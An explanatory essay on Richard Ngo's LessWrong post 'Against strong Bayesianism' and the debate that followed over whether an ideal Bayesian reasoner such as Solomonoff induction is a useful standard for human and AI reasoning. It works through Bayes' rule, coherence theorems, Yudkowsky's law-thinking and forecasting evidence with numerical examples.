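# Richard Ngo's "Against strong Bayesianism" and the dispute over ideal reasoning

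## The ideal Bayesian reasoner and the case for using it as a standard

Richard Ngo is an independent AI researcher who previously worked on alignment at DeepMind and on governance at OpenAI, according to his profile page at MATS, an AI safety training programme. In spring 2020 he posted *Against strong bayesianism* on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk. He disputed the view, popular there, that the thinking of people and AI systems should be judged against that of an ideal Bayesian. This imagined reasoner has unlimited computing power, weighs every hypothesis and updates on evidence exactly as probability theory prescribes.

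### Credences and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, given as a number from 0 to 1. Bayes' rule, named after the 18th-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, turns the credence held before some evidence (the prior) into the credence to hold after it (the posterior):

posterior = prior × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true) ÷ (overall chance of the evidence)

For example, a claim might have a prior of 1%, with evidence that turns up 90% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. In 1,000 such cases, the claim is true in 10, and the evidence turns up in 9 of those. The claim is false in the other 990, and the evidence turns up in 99 of those. The claim is therefore true in 9 of the 108 cases with the evidence, so the posterior is 9/108, or 1/12. The evidence has multiplied the credence by about eight, but the claim is still probably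 false. Many people find this surprising. *Lesson plan*, a set of teaching notes, uses nearly the same numbers in a question about breast cancer screening and predicts that most students will answer about 91%, when the right answer is about 9%.

Why report 1/12 and not, say, 0.9? One way to settle it is to grade credences once the truth is known. Under squared error, the penalty is (1 − report)² if the claim turns out true and report² if it turns out false, so lower is better. Someone whose credence is 1/12 can work out what penalty to expect from each report:

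- Reporting 1/12: 1/12 × (11/12)² + 11/12 × (1/12)² ≈ 0.076
- Reporting 0.9: 1/12 × (0.1)² + 11/12 × (0.9)² ≈ 0.74

The same holds for any other report. If a reasoner with credence p reports q, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals p. A grading scheme like this, in which reporting one's true credence gives the best expected score, is called a proper scoring rule. Ngo accepts this much, and recommends proper scoring rules for judging credences.

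That expectation is calculated from the 1% prior, which may be wrong. If claims of this sort are true 30% of the time, the right posterior is about 0.79, and the person who guessed 0.9 will do far better than the person who computed 1/12. Bayes' rule guarantees the best use of a prior but doesn't specify where the prior should come from. On what Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, calls the establishment view among Bayesians, nothing else can specify this either. Rationality requires coherent credences, on this view, and the starting point is an assumption that will work well in some worlds and badly in others.

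### Solomonoff induction

The boldest attempt to fill the gap anyway dates from 1964, when the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a single prior for every prediction problem. Ngo uses the resulting method as the main example of an ideal Bayesian. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain it at length. In outline:

1. Write everything observed so far as a string of 0s and 1s.
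2. Treat every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing the string.
3. Give each program a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024, and an 11-bit program gets half that. The weight is also the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit.
4. Run all the programs and discard each one whose output fails to begin with the observed string.
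5. Look at what the survivors print next. The share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs printing a 1 is the credence that the next digit will be 1.

Discarding programs that don't print the data is an extreme case of Bayes' rule, because the data have probability 1 under a program that prints them and 0 under one that doesn't. Suppose the data so far are 010101 and, for simplicity, that only two programs remain: a 10-bit program that alternates 0 and 1 forever, and a 15-bit program that prints 010101 and then only 1s. The shorter program has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight of the longer one, so the credence that the next digit is 0 is 32/33, or about 97%. The reasoner never rules out a hypothesis that fits the data, but it gives a complicated one high credence only after the data have ruled out simpler ones.

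The performance guarantee is strong. Under the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, the penalty for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the credence given to what actually happened. If a 100-bit program is generating the data, the total penalty can't exceed 100 bits, however long the sequence runs. This is because the true program is never eliminated, so the surviving weight never falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Sterkenburg proves more generally that a weighted mixture of predictors never does worse than any of its members by more than a fixed amount, which depends only on that member's starting weight. This holds for every sequence, with no assumption about how nature works. Rathmanner and Hutter even argue that Solomonoff essentially solved the problem of induction.

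No computer can carry out the method, because the list of programs is infinite and no general test can distinguish programs that will never print anything more from those that are merely slow. A cleverer design would not help, because any method that learns every computable pattern must be uncomputable. Sterkenburg gives a short proof of this, adapted from an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a computable method did eventually predict every computable sequence correctly. We could then build a sequence by running the method at each step and choosing a digit to which it gives a credence of one half or less. This sequence is computable because the method is, yet the method never gives more than even odds to the next digit, so it never learns to predict the sequence.

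Approximations exist, but their guarantees are limited. Running more programs for longer brings the estimated weight of a string steadily closer to its true value from below. Predictions are ratios of these weights. Their estimates also converge eventually, but Sterkenburg shows that a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

There is also more than one version of Solomonoff induction, because a program's length depends on the programming language. Translating programs from one general-purpose language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, but for some pairs of languages that number is arbitrarily large. Two languages can therefore give very different credences for the same data. Solomonoff still thought the theory could be "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems", and its admirers have used it that way since.

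### Weak and strong Bayesianism

Ngo objects to strong Bayesianism, not to Bayesian statistics. *Against strong bayesianism* quotes a passage that separates the strong view from a weak one. Weak Bayesianism is the view that Bayesian methods are often the right tool in statistics and machine learning. Strong Bayesianism is the view that Bayesian probability is the standard for all good reasoning and explains why any successful method of reasoning works. The passage compares Bayesian probability to the "aspirin in willow bark". People chewed the bark for pain without knowing about the active ingredient, and on the strong view, scientists who reason well are being Bayesian whether they realise it or not.

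Ngo links to the passage without naming its author, the blogger nostalgebraist. It comes from a June 2017 critique, "bayes: a kinda-sorta masterpost", in which nostalgebraist thought weak Bayesianism might well be true but called strong Bayesianism "dead wrong". *One-Magisterium Bayes*, by the LessWrong user tristanm (2017), defended the strong view against this critique the same month, and nostalgebraist joined the discussion in the comments.

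Ngo's other quotation makes it hard to dismiss strong Bayesianism as a straw man, as some LessWrong readers have. It comes from *Beautiful Probability*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist whose writings LessWrong formed around, claims that Bayesian probability theory can explain both the successes and the failures of any approximation. His example is linear regression, the standard way of fitting a line to data. It gives the same answer as a Bayesian calculation that assumes bell-curve noise and treats all slopes as equally plausible beforehand, though it appears to have no Bayesian content. Statisticians often get better results by adding a penalty for steep slopes, which corresponds to a prior under which steep slopes are unlikely.

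Sterkenburg mentions an old complaint that one can reconstruct any conclusion after the fact as a Bayesian inference from some prior. If so, a Bayesian translation explains little by itself. The complaint applies only partly to the regression example, because the translation exposes an assumption (slopes are probably small) that a user can check against the problem.

### Coherence theorems

Defenders of Bayesian reasoning as the standard rely mainly on coherence theorems, which show that anyone who departs from probability theory is open to some specific kind of failure. The simplest kind is a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person considers fair individually but that together lose money whatever happens.

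Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it won't. This person will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the person spends $1.20 to receive $1. Credences that add up to less than 1 lead to the opposite mistake. With a credence of 0.4 on each side, the same person would turn down both tickets at 45 cents each, and so refuse a sure profit of 10 cents.

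That example shows only that credences at a single moment must fit together. A slightly longer one covers updating. Go back to the claim with the 1% prior, and imagine someone who accepts all the numbers given earlier but will jump to 0.9, not 1/12, on seeing the evidence. A bookmaker can proceed like this:

- Beforehand, the bookmaker pays this person $1 for a promise of $12 if the claim is true, with the deal cancelled if the evidence never appears. At odds of 1/12 the price is fair.
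- Also beforehand, the bookmaker sells the person a ticket worth $5 if the evidence appears. The chance of that is 10.8%, so the fair price is 54 cents.
- If the evidence does appear, the bookmaker sells back the $12 promise at the person's new price of $10.80.

If the evidence appears, the two $12 promises cancel and the person has lost $5.34. If it doesn't, the person has lost 54 cents. Someone who updates by Bayes' rule would buy the promise back for $1 and avoid this guaranteed loss.

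According to *The Bayesian Mindset*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, the theorems all show that either a person acts as if they assign a probability and a value to each outcome and pick the option with the highest expected value, or their decisions are inconsistent, self-defeating or odd in some other way. The person doesn't have to write down any probabilities. Yudkowsky also relies on Cox's theorem, which doesn't involve betting. It shows that any way of representing uncertainty by numbers that meets certain consistency conditions must be equivalent to probability theory. All these results rest on premises one can question (few people will bet at any price that matches their credences), but reaching the same conclusion from such different premises gives it some support.

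### Law-thinking

None of this gives a person with a finite brain practical instructions, and Yudkowsky acknowledges this in his most careful defence of the ideal, *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018). Law-thinking is his name for judging methods by a mathematical standard of the best possible result, even when no one can carry out the best method. A toolbox thinker sees a collection of methods that each suit some situations, and suspects that anyone who talks about a single optimum knows only one tool. The post grew out of a Twitter exchange in which the writer David Chapman described rationalism as the belief in "one weird trick" for correct thinking. Julia Galef, another writer on rationality, replied that there is one correct model in theory, that no single rule can approximate it, and that people can still collect tricks that bring them closer to it.

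Yudkowsky's central illustration is a maze. Every solvable maze has at least one shortest path, but someone standing at a junction can't simply choose it. They may do better with the left-hand rule, which means keeping their left hand on the wall as they walk. The rule needs almost no memory, and it works whenever walls connect the entrance to the exit. Even if the maze's owner truthfully tells the walker that the next right turn lies on the shortest path, the walker should still go left, because breaking the rule once could leave them circling a detached island of walls forever. A single step towards the ideal can therefore make the result much worse.

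The shortest path is still useful because it shows the walker that there is room for improvement, which might prompt someone to write a phone app that maps the maze and counts steps. It also explains why the app is better. The app's routes are shorter, and anyone can measure their length without knowing how the app works. In the same way, on Yudkowsky's view, a standard for judging results can be true and useful even if it is no use as a recipe.

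A Carnot engine is an idealised heat engine, and no engine running between the same two temperatures can be more efficient. Between 600 and 300 kelvin, for instance, the limit is 50%. Nobody can put a Carnot engine in a car, but the limit applies to every car engine, and engineers can use it to find where real engines lose efficiency, such as through heat leaking from the combustion chamber. Yudkowsky wants readers to see Bayes' rule as the same sort of limit. In the earlier example, the evidence was nine times as likely if the claim was true as if it was false, and no method, Bayesian or otherwise, can get more from it than that factor of nine. Any other update has a worse expected score, even if the person making it doesn't know Bayes' rule.

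*Beautiful Probability* uses an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes in which working statisticians dispute the Bayesian answer. Two medical researchers each treat 100 patients and cure 70. One had planned to stop at 100 patients, and the other had planned to continue until the cure rate was definitely above 60%. Conventional significance tests can give different results for the two experiments, but Bayes' rule gives the same result for both because the researchers' intentions don't change how likely these cures were under any given hypothesis about the drug. Yudkowsky concludes that at least one of the conventional analyses must leave out information or use the wrong calculation. Many statisticians would answer that researchers who are free to continue until the numbers look good will announce more false successes, and that a method should guard against this. They judge a procedure by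 how often it errs in the long run, which is a different standard from Yudkowsky's.

Yudkowsky concedes that people mistake the standard for a recipe. "The world is full of people who think they have the One True Recipe," Yudkowsky writes in the 2018 post. One example is a law-thinker who sends a wheelchair user down the "best" path although it includes a flight of stairs. Another assumes that mortgage securities behave independently because the mathematics is neater, proves that the safest ones will almost never default, and brings down a trading firm. Yudkowsky agrees that such people would benefit from a lecture on having a diverse toolbox, but denies that everyone needs it. No theorem can settle how often the ideal helps people and how often it misleads them, because that is a question about human beings. The concession also doesn't address Ngo's main complaint. The shortest path through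 a maze is still a path, whereas Ngo doubts that what an ideal Bayesian does is reasoning at all.

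## Ngo's argument that the ideal is a different kind of thing from reasoning

Ngo posted *Against strong bayesianism* no later than 30 April 2020, the date of the earliest link to it, and revised it after readers commented. He offers it as a set of intuitions, through examples and an invented dialogue. Put in order, they make three claims:

1. An idealised version of a process can be a different process altogether. Solomonoff induction gets its answers by running every possible program, which isn't how anything thinks. By default, then, we shouldn't expect to learn much about thinking by studying it.
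2. "Be more like an ideal Bayesian" gives a person no usable instruction. Much of what the ideal does makes sense only with unlimited computing power, and the theory doesn't tell a person which parts to copy.
3. Each useful habit that people credit to Bayesianism should therefore stand or fall on its own merits.

### Lookup tables and simulated universes

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, nicknamed Blockhead, that consists only of an enormous table listing what to do for every sequence of inputs it might receive. In Ngo's version, the table contains the best possible action for every sequence that takes less than a million years to observe, so for a million years Blockhead would act exactly like an ideal superintelligence. Ngo thinks studying Blockhead would still be a bad way to understand advanced AI, because nobody could come close to building it and, more importantly, because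 it does nothing like thinking.

If the machine receives one bit per step, there are two possible histories after one step, four after two and eight after three, so a three-step table needs 14 entries. A table for 300 steps needs about 4 × 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. At one bit per second, 300 steps take five minutes. For a table covering a million years at that rate, the number of entries would have more than nine trillion digits.

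Ngo warns that an unimaginably complex idealisation can hide things in the parts we can't imagine. Blockhead, for example, hides all the work of deciding what to do, which someone had to do to fill in its lookup table.

Such tables also appear in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. A tabular policy lists an action for each situation. Noughts and crosses has fewer than 6,000 positions, so a computer can store the best table for it, and researchers can prove theorems about such tables in general. Ngo thinks this makes them an effective distraction from what researchers want, which is policies that process information about their surroundings. In any non-trivial environment the best table is too large to learn, and a program that only looks up entries in it isn't processing information in that sense.

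Ngo then turns to Solomonoff induction. An ideal Bayesian must consider every way the universe could be, to be sure that the truth is among its hypotheses. We have no high-level language to describe all of these, so the only option is to list every program. To update on new evidence, the ideal must then know how each universe unfolds up to the moment the evidence arrives. Ngo concludes that it is "simulating every logically possible universe" rather than thinking.

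This description is loose, since a program only has to print the data, and one that prints alternating 0s and 1s forever would not normally be called a universe. The comparison with Blockhead is also imperfect, because Blockhead computes almost nothing, while Solomonoff induction computes more than any physical machine could. But both skip the hard parts of thinking. Solomonoff induction never has to invent a hypothesis, choose which hypotheses deserve attention or notice a connection it had missed.

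nostalgebraist makes a related point about the optimality theorems. They assume that a reasoner already has the full list of hypotheses and knows every logical relation between them, and getting to that position has costs of its own. For someone who isn't in that position, the advice amounts to "Solve a different problem so you can use my theorem".

The ideal can still serve as a standard for results, which is all that law-thinking requires. An exam's answer key is a different kind of thing from doing sums, but teachers can still use it to mark them. Ngo claims that studying the ideal won't teach us how reasoning works, just as reading the key won't teach anyone how pupils do arithmetic. That seems right about Blockhead but less certain about Solomonoff induction because, as several commenters pointed out, scientists often learn from limiting cases.

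### Alice tries to become more Bayesian

In the dialogue, Bob tells Alice that nobody can be exactly Bayesian but that trying to be more like the ideal will improve her beliefs. Alice takes this literally and makes a series of proposals, but Bob talks her out of nearly all of them.

Bob has just told Alice that much of the good reasoning she has already seen approximates Bayesianism, which is a reason to take it more seriously. But Alice proposes to ignore this, because ideal Bayesians don't update on old evidence. They are right not to, because they took full account of the evidence when it arrived. In the earlier example with a 1% prior, counting the evidence twice would raise the credence to 45% instead of 8%. People, however, often fail to see what their evidence implies. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. When Einstein showed in 1915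 that general relativity explained the discrepancy, physicists rightly counted this old fact in the new theory's favour.

Bob answers that ignoring old evidence makes sense only for someone who is logically omniscient, meaning someone who already knows every logical consequence of what they believe. Alice's proposal is bad advice, but it exposes a gap in Bayes' rule, which covers learning a new fact about the world but doesn't directly cover noticing what an old fact implies.

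Alice also asks whether she should think of as many sceptical hypotheses as she can, such as that she lives in a simulation or that an evil demon is deceiving her. The ideal considers every hypothesis because it has no limits on thinking. Alice has limited time, and Bob tells her not to waste it. She then reports a random thought that the universe contains exactly a googolplex of atoms (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), and asks whether she should update on it, since a higher power might have planted it to help her find the truth. Bob says that she needs common sense to decide when updating is worth the effort. Alice is being unfair to any theory that accounts for the time and effort thinking takes, since such a theory would imply that she should stop early. But deciding whether to pursue a line of thought also takes thought, so she needs common sense at some point, and the ideal doesn't supply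 it.

Alice next proposes that each of her hypotheses describe the entire universe. Bob says this is far too hard, and she settles for assigning probabilities to incomplete hypotheses. Her original demand was unfair because it comes from Solomonoff induction, whereas probability theory works just as well for "rain" and "no rain". Still, keeping incomplete hypotheses consistent is harder than the dialogue suggests.

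In a LessWrong discussion of nostalgebraist's critique, a commenter imagined someone who gives 98% to California being a US state in 2100 and, without thinking about the connection, an independent 98% to the US existing then. Since California can't be a state of a country that doesn't exist, the person rules out that combination and rescales the rest, which gives 97.96% for California being a state and 99.96% for the US existing. This looks sensible, so nostalgebraist tried the same procedure on longer chains in which each statement implies the next. With ten statements that all start at 70%, the last one ends up at 99.988%, although the person has learned nothing new about the world. The commenter replied that cherry-picked evidence would mislead any method in this way.

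Alice's weakest proposal is to calculate as many digits as possible. The ideal's credences are exact, but the extra digits matter little by Bayesians' own way of grading credences. Under squared error, rounding 1/12 to 0.08 adds about 0.00001 to the expected penalty. Bob makes an exception for mathematically precise problems. He could have added rare disasters, because under the logarithmic score, rounding a one-in-a-thousand risk down to zero brings an infinite penalty if the disaster happens.

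Alice's argument about certainty is stronger. Bayesians advise against credences of exactly 0 or 1, yet someone who updates by Bayes' rule treats the evidence itself as certain. Alice asks whether she should be that sure she has received the evidence she thinks she has. She shouldn't, because people misread test results and misremember conversations. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed taking a weighted average of the two possible posteriors instead. In the earlier example, the credence is 8.3% with the evidence and 0.1% without it, so someone who is 80% sure of having seen the evidence should have a credence of about 6.7%. *Radical Probabilism*, a later LessWrong post, explores ways of reasoning beyond the classical Bayesian picture. Alice's inference is therefore fair against Bayes' rule in its simplest form, but Jeffrey's repair still uses probabilities.

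Finally, Alice suggests that she needn't test her hypotheses by making predictions. An ideal Bayesian gains nothing by predicting, because it reaches the same posterior if it looks at the evidence first. Bob objects that people are biased, and that predictions keep them from making up explanations afterwards. This is Alice's best example, because advance prediction is one of the most valuable habits in science, and Bob's reason for it comes from human psychology, not from the ideal. One commenter replied that the contrast is itself useful, since it makes people ask why predictions matter.

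### What Ngo would keep

Alice asks what is left, and Bob answers that people should keep updating, treat degrees of belief as probabilities, start from base rates and correct those who misapply Bayes' rule in simple cases. She replies that frequentists, who interpret probability as long-run frequency, care about base rates too, and that changing one's mind when the evidence changes is obvious advice. Explicit calculations can also go badly wrong. Ngo had in mind a post, which he couldn't find again, that put the probability of human extinction from AI below 1 in 10²⁰⁰. Bob's remedy is to remember that all one's models might be wrong, which is an intuition rather than another calculation.

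Ngo accepts most of Bob's list. He also thinks the Bayesian view gives a good account of subjective probabilities as the outputs of a function that takes prior beliefs and all the evidence and returns numerical credences, which we should judge by a proper scoring rule. (In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, from 2024, he goes further and questions whether claims are simply true or false.) But he sees no need to justify any of this with optimality proofs about an unlimited reasoner, which he thinks give an "illusion of objectivity".

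In the comments, Ngo said he was arguing against the assumption that these habits form a natural cluster derived from Bayes' rule. Without that assumption, people could keep most of the habits, add others unrelated to Bayes' rule, and stop giving Bayesianism special status when thinking about AI.

One commenter found this ironic because if a machine keeps producing useful tools, that is evidence that the next one will be useful too, and Ngo seemed to be asking people to ignore it. Another replied that the machine's track record was in dispute, since people may have found the tools elsewhere and connected them to the machine afterwards.

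Someone else asked why Ngo insisted on proper scoring rules if he wanted to do without optimality proofs. The case for such rules is itself a small optimality result, that an honest report gives the best expected score. But the proof takes only a line of algebra and doesn't involve a reasoner who considers every hypothesis, so Ngo can accept it without accepting strong Bayesianism.

### The objection that the dialogue refutes nothing

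Daniel Filan, an AI alignment researcher, complains in *DanielFilan's Shortform Feed* that LessWrong authors overuse dialogues. The character who represents the opposing view rarely makes the best case for it, so readers can get a false picture of that view. Filan also posted this complaint under *Against strong bayesianism*, where his main objection was that many of Bob's answers already follow from Yudkowsky's position. Someone who skips far-fetched hypotheses to save time is approximating, and Yudkowsky has always said that people must approximate.

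Filan added that it was worth asking how strong the evidence from a random thought is, and that simulating future worlds feels to him like thinking. He saw "almost no connection" between Ngo's arguments and his thesis. Someone replied by asking how Bob could both represent Yudkowsky accurately and be a poor stand-in for him. Filan explained that much of what Bob says follows from Yudkowsky's view, but that the dialogue presents it as a series of concessions.

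Ngo changed the post in response to comments. The original version quoted Yudkowsky as claiming that any approximation succeeds only as far as it matches what an ideal Bayesian would calculate, and fails because of the differences. Ngo admitted that he hadn't properly rebutted this, and that reading it as a claim about how people actually think was "a bit of a stretch". He replaced the quotation with the line about Bayesian probability explaining the successes and failures of any approximation. He also added "strong" to the title, with an explanation at the start, to make clear that he wasn't attacking Bayesian statistics.

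In the third change, Ngo withdrew his criticism that Block had drawn bad conclusions from Blockhead, after a commenter quoted Block's paper. Block had argued that two systems could behave identically although only one is intelligent, because they process information differently. Ngo had confused this with the philosopher John Searle's aim in the Chinese Room, another thought experiment about machines and understanding. Ngo kept the Blockhead example, and the correction if anything helps his argument, since Block's conclusion is one of its premises.

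Filan is right that the dialogue doesn't refute Yudkowsky. In Yudkowsky's maze, a single step towards the shortest path can leave the walker worse off, so law-thinking already predicts that Alice will get into trouble. The new quotation doesn't change this, because none of Alice's proposals is an example of successful reasoning that Bayesian probability can't explain. The dialogue does count against Bob's opening advice to try to be more like the ideal. Ngo was also criticizing AI safety researchers who use mathematical models of near-ideal reasoning, but said he didn't have time for a thorough critique of their work.

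### Chapman's earlier critique and a later one

David Chapman, whose remarks on Twitter helped prompt Yudkowsky's account of law-thinking, had already criticised LessWrong's Bayesianism. A discussion under one of his posts concluded that many people get simple, practical insights from LessWrong that they could understand without the Bayesian framework. Ngo broadly agreed and wished he had remembered Chapman's work while writing. Chapman also argues that probability theory extends only part of logic. It handles statements joined by "and", "or" and "not", but not general reasoning with "all" and "some". One commenter thought this argument stronger than Ngo's because it would apply even to a reasoner with unlimited computing power, though Ngo replied that parts of Chapman's critique do depend on limits on computing power. By contrast, *On first looking into Chapman's "Pop Bayesianism"*, a Slate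 Star Codex post, defends Bayesianism as a middle way between certainty and total doubt, in which people hold uncertain views and revise them as evidence comes in. Ngo could accept nearly all of that defence without invoking an ideal reasoner.

Ngo argues that the Bayesian ideal is irrelevant to thinking. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a 2025 LessWrong post, instead questions whether it is ideal. The post questions why coherence, which here means having credences that obey the probability axioms and updating them by Bayes' rule, should matter most. It suggests that two other properties are more important: getting closer to the truth as data accumulate, and calibration, which means that things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Some incoherent methods have both. Conformal inference, a family of methods, guarantees calibration under mild conditions, even with limited data.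 A coherent Bayesian with a bad prior has no such guarantee, but will still be almost certain of being well calibrated in the long run.

The post also challenges Yudkowsky's linear regression example. The matching prior has to be even over all slopes, but slopes have no upper limit, and no genuine probability distribution can be even over an infinite range. A commenter replied that a very wide distribution gives practically the same answer. Ngo responded that in this case the Bayesian method is approximating the ordinary one, not the other way round.

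The post's point that coherence is all or nothing also supports Ngo directly. A reasoner who is nearly Bayesian in most senses still violates the conditions of the coherence theorems, so the theorems don't show that becoming "more Bayesian" makes anyone better off.

The argument about calibration is weaker against Solomonoff induction than against a Bayesian with an arbitrary prior, because Solomonoff induction guarantees a fixed limit on its total penalty. But the limit can be loose. For a 100-bit program it is 100 bits, the same as the penalty for guessing at 100 tosses of a fair coin. That is negligible over a million predictions, but over the first hundred it guarantees nothing better than guessing.

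## Whether aiming at the ideal improves human reasoning

Trying to approach an ideal could help people think better even if the ideal is nothing like thinking. Several commenters on *Against strong bayesianism* believed the Bayesian ideal had helped them in this way. The most detailed account came from someone who had worked on a large company's spelling and grammar checker.

### The spelling checker and other practical replies

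Part of the checker multiplied a prior by the strength of some evidence, as Bayes' rule requires, but the code was scattered across many files and nobody remembered what it did. The strength of evidence is the probability of seeing it if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Over the years, engineers had raised each of these probabilities to an adjustable power and fitted the powers to data. The commenter reconstructed the formula, saw that the two powers differed, and could think of no good reason for the difference.

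Unequal powers can make worthless evidence change the odds. Suppose the evidence has a 10% chance either way, so that it should change nothing. If the first chance is raised to the power of 1 and the second to the power of one half, the formula gives 0.1 ÷ 0.32, which cuts the odds by about two-thirds. With equal powers, the ratio stays at 1. The commenter then checked how colleagues had chosen the powers, and found that some of the test data had also been used to fit the program, which made bad settings look good. They fixed the test and made the powers equal, and performance improved "quite a bit".

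This is a good example of law-thinking, since a mathematical standard exposed an unnoticed fault. But the program was already doing a Bayesian calculation, so a weak Bayesian would also expect Bayes' rule to help debug it. The powers also ended up equal to each other but not to 1, the value Bayes' rule strictly requires. The commenter credited the same way of thinking with five of the seven biggest successes of their career. Another commenter, a data journalist for ten years, reported that Bayesian calculation very rarely helped them work out the truth of a story. These accounts show that the ideal can help, but we can't tell from them how often it does.

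Another defence was that Bayes' rule explains why many separate mistakes are mistakes. One commenter's list included the conjunction fallacy (rating "A and B" as more likely than A alone) and counting both an event and its absence as support for a favourite idea. Probability theory rules out both. It rules out the second because a prior must equal the average of the posteriors with and without the evidence, weighted by the chance of each. If seeing the evidence raises the credence, not seeing it must therefore lower it. In the earlier example with a 1% prior, the weighted average is 10.8% × 8.33% + 89.2% × 0.11%, or about 1%.

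The list also included being misled by suggestive variable names, as when a programmer calls part of a program "understanding" and then believes that it understands. No formula rules out this mistake. Someone replied that people may mention Bayes' rule when explaining a good habit that doesn't depend on it, just as a bank robber could wave a "2 + 2 = 4" flag without arithmetic being to blame for the robbery.

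Ngo debated a commenter who could think of no better way to teach updating than Bayes' rule, because it prompts people to ask what they believed beforehand and how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true. The commenter added that many people with advanced degrees in philosophy still treat belief as all or nothing. Ngo had already accepted degrees of belief in the post. On updating, he replied that long before Bayes, people were asking what they used to believe and what they had learned. The formula makes this process more precise, but Ngo thought it also makes the process less applicable, because people adopt the parts of a precise update that they agree with and ignore the rest.

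The commenter suggested that their real disagreement might be about how well anyone can teach these ideas without the formula. That seems right, and an experiment could test whether the formula helps by teaching it to one group and only the habits to another, then scoring both groups' forecasts.

### What becoming more coherent involves

The person in the earlier example has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. These credences are incoherent and can be repaired in many ways. The table shows the total squared error for each repair.

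| Credences (rain, no rain) | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 (the original) | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

The last three rows are all perfectly coherent. Moving to 0.5 and 0.5 is certain to improve accuracy, but only slightly. Moving to 0.9 and 0.1 could improve it a lot or reduce it a lot, depending on the weather. Among coherent pairs, only those with a credence in rain between about 0.49 and 0.51 are more accurate than the original whether or not it rains. This person therefore can't work out what to believe just from the advice to become more coherent, and most of the accuracy at stake depends on knowing something about the weather.

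A result by the philosopher Julia Staffel still supports approximating the ideal. According to Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, she showed that anyone with incoherent credences can move them towards coherence in a way that is guaranteed to improve accuracy and reduce exposure to Dutch books. Moving from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.55, for example, cuts the penalty to 0.505 either way and halves the sure loss on the pair of $1 tickets, from 20 cents to 10.

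Staffel's result, part of which she developed with Glauber De Bona, partly answers the complaint that coherence is all or nothing, because it shows that a reasoner who will never be fully coherent can still gain by moving closer. But only some ways of moving closer are guaranteed to help. Moving to 0.9 and 0.15 brings the credences much closer to coherence, since their sum falls from 1.2 to 1.05, but it raises the penalty on a dry day from 0.52 to about 1.53.

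A safe route is easy to find with two statements but soon becomes hard to find as more are added. Three unrelated statements can be true or false in eight combinations, so a full set of credences takes seven numbers (the eighth is whatever remains). Twenty statements take more than a million. People can't work with that many numbers in their heads, and repairing one link at a time can produce nonsense, as happened in nostalgebraist's ten-statement chain.

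The difficulty remains even if approximate answers are enough. Suppose you have 20 independent yes-or-no questions, with a credence of one half in each answer, and a long list of conditions that some combination of answers may or may not satisfy. Someone also tosses 40 fair coins out of sight. You learn only that either the answers meet all the conditions or every coin landed heads. How confident should you be that every coin landed heads?

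- If no combination of answers can meet the conditions, the credence should be 1.
- If even one combination can, its chance is 1 in 2²⁰, against 1 in 2⁴⁰ for the coins, so the credence should be below one in a million.

Even a rough estimate that only places a probability on the correct side of one half can be enough to reveal whether any combination of true and false statements satisfies a set of conditions. A computer can check every combination for 20 statements, but for several hundred, no known method is fast in every case. Even approximate Bayesian updating is therefore intractable in general. Many practical problems, such as checking spelling, are much easier because most statements have little bearing on one another. But finding a good approximation requires knowledge of the particular problem, which the Bayesian ideal doesn't supply.

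### Forecasting and the "Bayesian mindset"

Holden Karnofsky's *Bayesian Mindset* gives the fullest account of how to apply the ideal to everyday decisions. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, recommends turning opinions into observable predictions, giving each a probability, and deciding how much each outcome matters. For example, he wouldn't buy a $10 travel insurance policy with a 1% chance of refunding a $500 fare, because it is worth only about $5.

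A harder example is whether to visit two friends indoors during the pandemic. Karnofsky put the chance of catching COVID-19 at 1 in 2,000 and the harm of catching it at about 80 lost days of life, counting death, long illness and time in bed. The expected loss from the visit was therefore about an hour of life, and he had to decide whether seeing his friends was worth that.

When there are no statistics, Karnofsky estimates such probabilities by imagining bets, such as a ticket that pays $100 if fully self-driving cars are on sale by 2030. He wouldn't pay $80 for it or sell it for $20, so his credence is between 20% and 80%, and he can narrow the range by doing research. He calls this approach Bayesian because it allows probabilities that rest on intuition alone. He says little about Bayes' rule and has seen few people use it explicitly for such decisions. A commenter on the Effective Altruism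 Forum copy of *bayesian mindset* pointed out that giving claims a specific, testable meaning is just as useful to frequentists.

The best evidence for these habits comes from forecasting. According to Karnofsky, most people start out badly overconfident, but training can make them calibrated surprisingly quickly. *On first looking into Chapman's "Pop Bayesianism"* similarly argues that putting numbers on beliefs makes calibration tests and prediction markets possible. Calibration alone isn't enough, though. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. Karnofsky also points to the blogger Scott Alexander, whose yearly predictions are well calibrated and often far from obvious.

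Larger-scale evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, in which ordinary people forecast world events. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, a May 2026 LessWrong post by the alignment researcher Seth Herd, attributes the best forecasters' success to breaking problems into parts, updating often and adjusting their confidence to match their accuracy. These forecasters consistently beat untrained experts.

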